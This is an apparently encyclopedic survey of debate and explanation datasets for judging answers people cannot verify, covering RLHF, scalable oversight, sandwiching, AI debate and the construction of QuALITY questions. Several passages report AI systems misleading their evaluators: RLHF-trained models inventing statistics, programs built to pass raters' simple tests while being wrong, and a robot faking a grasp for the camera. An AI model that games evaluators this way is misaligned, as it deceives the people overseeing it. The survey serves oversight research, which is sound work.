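# Debate and explanation datasets for judging answers that people cannot verify

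## Background: answers without an answer key

Debate and explanation datasets contain questions, their answers, and texts that support or attack a possible answer, such as arguments, quotations and critiques. They usually also include a record of what people decided after reading these texts. Researchers build them to study how people can judge answers they have no way to check.

The subject grew out of work on question-answering systems, which are programs that take a question, sometimes along with a document, and return an answer. These systems are easy to test with an answer key. The key holds the ground truth, which is the correct answer to each question according to a source the experimenters trust, and they mark the system by counting how many of its answers match. Without a key, a judge has to decide whether each answer is correct. The judge is usually a person and sometimes a language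 model.

Most systems give judges an explanation along with the answer. An explanation is any text that supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. An argument is an explanation whose author was assigned an answer and writes to persuade the judge to choose it. The author may know that the answer is wrong.

### Where ground truth comes from

For hard questions, the answer key comes from experts, and experts make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team gave the problems to AI agents and graded their final answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to fail several of them. The team went back to the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they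 had corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Training a model against the first version of that answer key would have penalized it for correct answers. The errors were found only because the model and the expert disagreed, and when both make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to recheck the answer.

Other physics benchmarks have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six benchmarks, in which 63 per cent of the error cases examined came from faults in the benchmark materials. In many of these cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. Physics calculations are also a relatively easy case, since an expert can find the mistake by rechecking the working.

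### How ratings become a training signal

Human judgement is used to train language models as well as to mark their answers. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's opinions of its output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons from non-experts were enough to teach programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

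For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps:

1. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions and instructions.
2. People compare responses to the same prompt and say which is better. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives any response a single number, its reward.
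3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The second step usually rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises a response's chance to about 73 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The fit uses only which responses people chose, with no measure of whether those responses are true.

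Suppose raters see one correct and one wrong answer to a question they cannot check. If the two read equally well, the raters split evenly, both answers get the same reward, and training does not favour the correct one. If the wrong answer is more fluent and 73 raters in 100 pick it, its reward is one point higher than the correct answer's.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates the effect of the third step on a lead like that. The paper is about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but its theorem applies to any trait of a response. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If a model at first gives the correct and the wrong answer equally often, and the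 wrong answer has a one-point lead, the trained model gives the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent at β = 3. Training can therefore turn a modest bias in the raters into an error the model makes almost every time. The effect is weaker if the original model almost never gives the wrong answer, because the probability being multiplied is close to zero.

The usual reason for expecting human comparisons to work, Lambert writes, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is true for many tasks. When it isn't, RLHF trains models to sound truthful without necessarily being so, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. OpenAI saw a physical version of this problem in 2017, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between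 the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the person watching as if it was grasping the object.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with text. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of around 5,000 words, and reduced the answer options to two. Llama 2, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, chose an option and argued for it. Evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The experiment used two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of this task and one based on general chatbot preferences.

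After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers 6 percentage points more often with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 points more often with the general one, while the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with the task-specific reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the general one. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

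The model is small and old, and three minutes is very little time for a passage that long, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems. But raters in practice do tend to be short of time, as Wen and colleagues note. More time would help only up to a point. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class the difficulty as fundamental because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

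In some fields, developers can get around this problem by training on the results of a program's checks, such as unit tests for code. Lambert describes this method as the newest main stage of further training. Developers still use human feedback for qualities that no program can score.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot evaluate unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), where the problem was mostly that evaluation takes too long. Ideally, for example, an office-cleaning robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and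 these do not perfectly track what the user cares about.

In that picture, people could judge the answer if they had enough time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set a harder goal of supervision that stays reliable once models have knowledge or abilities that their supervisors lack, or are acting to mislead them. This is hard to study because if a system outperformed every expert, nobody could tell whether the supervision had worked.

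In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to practise beforehand. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then find a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups. Cotra's leading example was health advice. The training data for GPT-3, a language model of the time, included a vast amount of text about illness, but by default the model would imitate a random internet user, and a person without medical training could not easily tell when it was giving the best answer it could.

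Bowman and colleagues carried out the first such experiment. In the full design, non-experts work with an unreliable model and without help from experts, who only assess the outcome at the end. For their trial run, the team used an answer key instead of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Some worked on MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Others worked on QuALITY with five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the whole story.

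| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. This is encouraging, but the result needs some discounting. It rests on eight participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded two more who had scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, and so hardly counted as non-experts. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system would.

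The assistant also raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while accuracy rose from 57 to 75. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to object. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same study design to people who ask a model for software they lack the expertise to check.

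### Debate

A person chatting with one assistant has to catch its mistakes alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving that work to a second AI system, as a game:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
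5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider everything that might be relevant, because the agents have an incentive to steer the debate towards the point that decides the question.

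Irving and colleagues use the notation of complexity theory to show what the opponent adds. Write H(q, x) for the judge's verdict on question q after reading a text x. A system that trains on approval alone is looking for some x that gets a yes:

∃x H(q, x)

With a gullible judge, such a text can exist for a false answer too. An opponent makes the requirement stricter, because the text now has to survive every possible reply y:

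∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further round adds another layer. If the players are perfect and the judge is a fast algorithm, a debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions the same judge could settle by checking one supporting text. "AI safety via debate" presents this result as an analogy, and it is weak evidence about how debate works with human judges, who do not behave like reliable algorithms.

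Debate with human judges depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, an agent's best way to win is to tell the truth. The paper treats whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question and gives reasons for doubt. A judge may already believe the false statement that one side opens with, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

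True answers do not seem to be much more persuasive than false ones when nobody argues against them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language-model assistants argued for answers that the researchers had assigned to them, some true and some false. The researchers found no evidence that the assistants were more persuasive overall when the answer was true. Debate adds an opponent who can point out false claims, in the hope that this will give true answers an advantage.

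In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier. One program claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

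Later experiments with people adopted two features of this toy experiment. First, the debaters could see information that was hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues created this knowledge gap because they had no debaters that could reason better than the judge. Second, they decided in advance which side would lie. The original game doesn't require anyone to lie, but testing whether honesty wins requires a liar in every round.

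### What a dataset adds

This theory cannot establish how often real people pick the right side, so researchers use datasets to measure it. Each entry holds a question with a known answer, one or more arguments, and the decision of a judge who could not see the answer key and had little or no access to the source text. Researchers can compare judges who read the arguments with judges who did not. If lies are easy to refute, the judges who read the arguments should choose correctly more often. If a good argument for a wrong answer is as persuasive as one for the right answer, the arguments will leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. When judges also state their confidence, researchers can check whether the judges know when they are guessing.

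The earliest dataset of this kind, from 2022, paired a written argument for the right answer with one for a wrong answer. A year later, Michael and colleagues recorded whole debates between people and compared them with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

A question can have an answer key only if somebody can answer it, so experimenters create the judge's ignorance artificially, by hiding the story or setting a time limit. Irving raises this problem in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. In the experiments so far, the debaters' advantage has been knowledge. In tasks that call for reasoning, their advantage may be something else, which hiding a text doesn't simulate well. The key can also be wrong, as the physicists found, and then a judge convinced by a sound argument would be recorded as having been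 fooled by a false one.

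## Why people misjudge answers they cannot check

People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by things like its explanation, how well that explanation reads, and what they already believed. They can also look for more information if they think it is worth the effort. Researchers have found that each of these can lead to mistakes.

### One-sided explanations

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them tell whether an AI system's answer is right. Many early studies found that people made more accurate decisions when the system explained itself. This seemed to show that explanations help people decide when to trust a system, since the reasons for a wrong answer should make less sense. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the systems in these studies were more accurate than the people. In one study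 of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 per cent alone, the system scored 87 per cent, and people with the system's help scored 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have raised their score.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems that were about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either sorted beer or book reviews into positive and negative or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument written by experts for the logic questions.

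Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them, while the system alone scored 84 per cent. When the system was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. It made them more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the system's mistakes there.

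In later studies, explanations made people rely on a system more, but the studies differ on how much of the increase was reliance on wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so overall accuracy did not improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, though the explanation made them more confident.

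### Measuring false trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates who could follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry papers of a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long working before it answers, supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

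The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw the model's full working, known as its reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
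|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If R is the percentage of right answers that people accept and W the percentage of wrong ones, then in an experiment where half the answers are wrong,

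False trust = W / (R + W)

This is 43.9 per cent with a one-sided argument (58.0 / (74.0 + 58.0)) and 40.9 per cent with arguments for and against (46.9 / (67.7 + 46.9)).

False trust depends on how often the system is wrong. When a share b of its answers is wrong, the formula becomes bW / (bW + (1 − b)R). If only one answer in ten had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given false trust of 8.0 per cent with the one-sided argument and 7.1 per cent with both sides. False-trust figures from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the systems were wrong equally often.

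False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers. This happened when people saw a one-sided argument instead of no explanation, because their acceptance of right answers rose by more.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell whether it is right. Their results don't support such a sharp contrast. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and they tied for the highest accuracy. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with no explanation.

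The experiment is also small. Each condition has about 200 judgements, half of them on wrong answers, so acceptance of wrong answers would have to differ by about 14 points between two conditions to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, but their percentages imply the underlying counts, and a standard test of two proportions gives these results:

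- **Wrong answers accepted:** 58 of 100 with a one-sided argument and 45 of 96 with both sides (p ≈ 0.12).
- **False trust:** 58 of 132 accepted answers with a one-sided argument and 45 of 110 with both sides (p ≈ 0.63).
- **Right answers accepted:** 74 of 100 with a one-sided argument and 58 of 96 with no explanation (p ≈ 0.04).

The advantage of showing both sides could therefore be chance. The last difference is significant at the usual threshold, but it would not be after correcting for the number of comparisons. These tests also treat all judgements as independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

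An older experiment gives better evidence about showing people both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations, and its verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims.

| Accuracy | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
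|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People judged less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no explanation. Compared with a one-sided explanation, showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were significant. The two effects cancel out when 40 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. About 22 per cent of ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong, so showing both sides would have lowered overall accuracy by about six points. Showing both sides may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

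### Fluent reasoning

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for the one-sided argument (83 per cent) and least often for the actual reasoning traces (56.5 per cent). A different model had written the one-sided argument after seeing the AI's answer, so the argument could not show how the AI had reached it.

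When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of answers, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent of answers and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. A readable trace may have persuaded them, but people who already believed an answer may also have been more likely to call its trace helpful.

People in the experiment by Si and colleagues often said they had trusted a wrong explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or because they knew nothing about the topic. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranked fifth. ChatGPT's explanation for the claim gave his rank as third, and its explanation against the claim gave it as fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to tell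 which is right.

A reader can still notice when an explanation contradicts itself, though this helps only as long as models make such mistakes. Noticing a contradiction accounted for 40.7 per cent of the cases in which people saw a wrong one-sided explanation and still judged the claim correctly. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about where a politician died was false, then gave facts that supported it.

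In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent before feedback training. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. For a question about academic publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". These changes help explain why evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training.

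Later work has cast doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given the stories, so the model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the reward model based on general chatbot preferences raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

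Wen and colleagues reply that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short. Their reply appears in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their objection weakens the claim that standard training produces this result, but it does not change the finding that people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers once training had favoured arguments that sounded good.

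A model doesn't need special training to argue well for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a language model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans, each unsure about the theory they discussed. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

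Length may make reasoning seem better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell which were right. Judges in some debate experiments have also preferred longer arguments. The paper adds that explanations can help when they make it easy to see how a person's reasoning differs from the model's.

### First impressions

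People who check a model's work usually know what it answered and expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of judges in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is a closely related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it.

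In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer and a probability, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half of them also read an argument for each option before the chat. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked the model directly beforehand, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

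People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the model's answers. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less. Recchia and colleagues measured this shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives to the model's answer. Log-odds rose by an average of 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50 per cent would end up about 82 per cent confident in a right answer and 69 per cent confident in a wrong one.

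The model's answer influenced people less when they had read arguments for both options, with an average rise of 1.07 compared with 1.60 for people who had not read them. Final accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without, but the study found no significant overall benefit. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues. A possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

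Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which the model's own answer was wrong but the person went on to give the right one. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

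The second study gave people more time and let them use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each, earning at least $17.50 per question. They stated a probability before getting any help, again after reading an answer and argument from GPT-4, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

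The list of suggested questions made no significant difference. People with it scored 73 per cent and people without it scored 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to be useful, so this is a weak test of guided research in general.

After searching online, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Some of those claims had no bearing on the choice. In one Lojban question, both options began with the same words, so confirming GPT-4's translation of them could not show which option was right.

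Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The questions were hard, and someone who searched fairly could also have chosen the wrong option. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored only 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show what people would have believed about the wrong answers if GPT-4 had not suggested them first.

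Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and an assistant together did better than either alone. On the exam questions, participants who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the assistant when you don't. This strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone without anyone judging an argument, and its benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

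### The cost of checking

Checking an answer takes time and often doesn't make people's judgments more accurate. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took 1.01 minutes per claim with ChatGPT's explanation and 2.53 minutes with ten passages from Wikipedia. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74 per cent with the explanation and 73 per cent with the passages, although people were more accurate with the passages when ChatGPT was wrong.

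Agreeing with ChatGPT every time would have taken seconds and scored about 78 per cent. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, copying GPT-4 would have scored 75 per cent, while people who spent 20 minutes researching each question scored 73 or 74 per cent. In both experiments, agreeing was a sensible choice for anyone who only wanted as many correct answers as possible. With the beer reviews, by contrast, people could often tell from the review that the system was wrong, and they scored higher with its help than it did alone.

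Raters who save effort with quick checks also make it easier for a model to get wrong answers accepted. Wen and colleagues found this in a second task, in which people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. After this training, evaluators accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong programs, up from 29.6 per cent.

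The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests they wrote themselves. Some wrong programs passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed them all but passed only 26.8 per cent of the dataset's full tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full tests but was more obviously wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. The critics also found cut-off inputs in about 30 per cent of the problems in this task, but they did not rerun the training.

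A judge who always agrees with a system is right as often as the system is, but those judgements don't show which answers are wrong. Experimenters can expose this by making half of the answers wrong, as Palod and colleagues did, so that a judge who always agrees scores only 50 per cent. The drawback is that people normally use systems that are right more than half the time, and so have better reason to trust them.

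## Making test questions that the judge cannot check

Even when half of the answers are wrong, judges could score well by finding the right ones themselves, so experimenters need questions that they, but not the judge, can answer. Several of the best-known debate experiments take their questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that also appeared in the sandwiching experiment. Readers can answer most of its questions after reading the text, but often not after only skimming it.

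### How QuALITY works

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected 6,737 questions about 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories, with some magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or roughly 4,000 words. The team worked in four steps:

1. Two freelance writers, many with degrees or teaching experience in literature, each read a text and wrote ten questions with four answer options.
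2. Five people tried each question against the clock. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked. Then the text appeared for 40 seconds, in which they could skim it or search for keywords, and they had 5 more seconds to choose.
3. Three or five people read the whole text with no time limit and answered the same questions. They also said whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text it depended on, and which wrong option was the best distractor.
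4. The majority vote of the untimed readers and the writer set the answer key. The team dropped a question if there was no majority or if most readers found it ambiguous or unanswerable, which removed about 12 per cent of them.

The hard subset is the 3,360 questions that most timed readers got wrong. Writers earned a bonus for each question that timed readers missed, as long as careful readers found it clear and agreed with the writer's answer.

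Individual hurried readers chose the right answer 48.2 per cent of the time, and individual unhurried readers agreed with the key 91.2 per cent of the time. The second figure is slightly inflated because those readers' votes helped to set the key. Pang and colleagues therefore gave each question in a sample to three new readers, whose majority vote matched the key on 93.5 per cent of all the sampled questions and 89.1 per cent of the hard ones.

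A question can be hard in this sense without requiring much of the story. Raters judged that the answer depended on a third of the text or more in only 26.1 per cent of their ratings for hard questions, compared with 21.7 per cent for easy ones. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses 202 of the questions, found that most could be solved from extracted paragraphs. Pang and colleagues had concluded that extracts were not enough, because the best model they tested reached only 78.3 per cent accuracy even when the right answer was used to search for relevant sentences. But the language models of 2021 were weak readers, so this score may reflect their limits more than what the questions require.

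If *L-Eval* is right, a hurried reader's main difficulty is finding the relevant paragraph. This suits a debate experiment, because a debater who has read the story can point to that paragraph.

### From four options to two

A debate has two sides, so experimenters keep the right answer and only the strongest wrong one. If they kept an obviously silly option, judges could choose correctly without reading any arguments. *L-Eval* reprints a typical question: why did a character called Syme accept a mission with a man called Tate? According to the key, he felt he would collect a reward along the way. The wrong options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life and jumped at the adventure.

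Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used a wrong option if it met at least one of two conditions:

- At least three of the five timed readers had chosen it as their answer.
- More than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor.

They discarded questions that had no such option. A year later, Michael and colleagues counted only the untimed readers' votes and chose the wrong option that received the most.

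The first condition finds wrong answers that fool people who skim, and the second finds wrong answers that look tempting to people who know the story. Neither is very precise. Untimed readers often disagreed about the best distractor, with a median agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Michael and colleagues took 59 per cent of their questions from the part of QuALITY with only three untimed readers, so two votes could decide which wrong answer a debater had to defend.

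When the debaters are language models, a plausible distractor also keeps them arguing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that models assigned a wrong answer would often concede, which they attributed to training that rewards honesty. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so it raises accuracy without showing whether debate itself helps. Concessions were a serious problem with exam questions such as those in MMLU, because a persuasive proof of a wrong answer is hard to write. With a long story, a debater can usually find some quotations that seem to support the best distractor.

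Cutting the options to two also raises the score for pure guessing from 25 to 50 per cent. This leaves less room for arguments to improve accuracy, and experimenters need more judgements to detect an improvement.

### Why experimenters use obscure fiction

Judges who already know something about a topic can answer from memory and ignore the arguments. They can't do this with a made-up story they have never read. In the 2023 debates, Michael and colleagues asked judges how likely each answer was to be correct before they read any arguments. The judges gave probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates, and between 35 and 65 per cent in 97 per cent.

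The story also has to be long enough that the debaters can't show the judge all of it. Stories in these debates averaged about 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, so together the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8 per cent of an average story in one round.

The wording of a question and its options can hint at the answer, so judges who say 50 per cent may still know more than they think. In a test by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and its two options chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, though this is a rough figure based on just 24 questions. Pang and colleagues found a similar problem with the four-option questions. Their best model scored 43.3 per cent without seeing the text, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An experiment should therefore compare judges who read arguments with judges who saw only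 the question and options, rather than with chance.

The science fiction stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. This overlap between training data and test material is called contamination. It does no harm when a model is a debater, since debaters are supposed to know the story. But a model judge might have memorized the plot and choose the right answer regardless of what the debaters wrote.

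Khan and colleagues tested whether their model judges remembered the answers by giving them only the question and options. The judges scored 48 per cent, about what guessing would produce, so they showed no sign of it. The test can't rule out that a quotation in a debate would help a model recall the answer, and it has to be repeated for each new model. The answers to QuALITY's test set are private, but both debate experiments used the training and development sets, whose answers are public, so a newer model could have been trained on the answers as well as the stories.

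### Other ways to create a knowledge gap

Hiding a text is one of several ways to put a judge at a disadvantage. Each resembles a different real situation.

| Source of the gap | Real situation it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reading time | A rater who could check each answer but has too many to get through | Answers that the rater could not check even with unlimited time |
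| Hidden text | A supervisor whose AI system has read far more than they have | Differences in reasoning ability |
| Missing expertise | A layperson who depends on a specialist's advice | Questions on which specialists disagree |
| Judge weaker than the arguer | People supervising a system more capable than they are | Human judgement, if the weaker judge is also a model |
| Unfamiliar topic | A reader meeting a subject for the first time | Any firm barrier to learning about it |

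**Limited time.** Parrish and colleagues let judges see the whole story for 90 seconds, which they admit made the task more artificial than they wanted. Time limits are easy to impose, but a limit that stops beginners from finding the answer may not stop judges who have spent weeks getting better at searching. The timed readers who tested QuALITY's questions scored 39.5 per cent in the first round and 58.4 per cent in the last.

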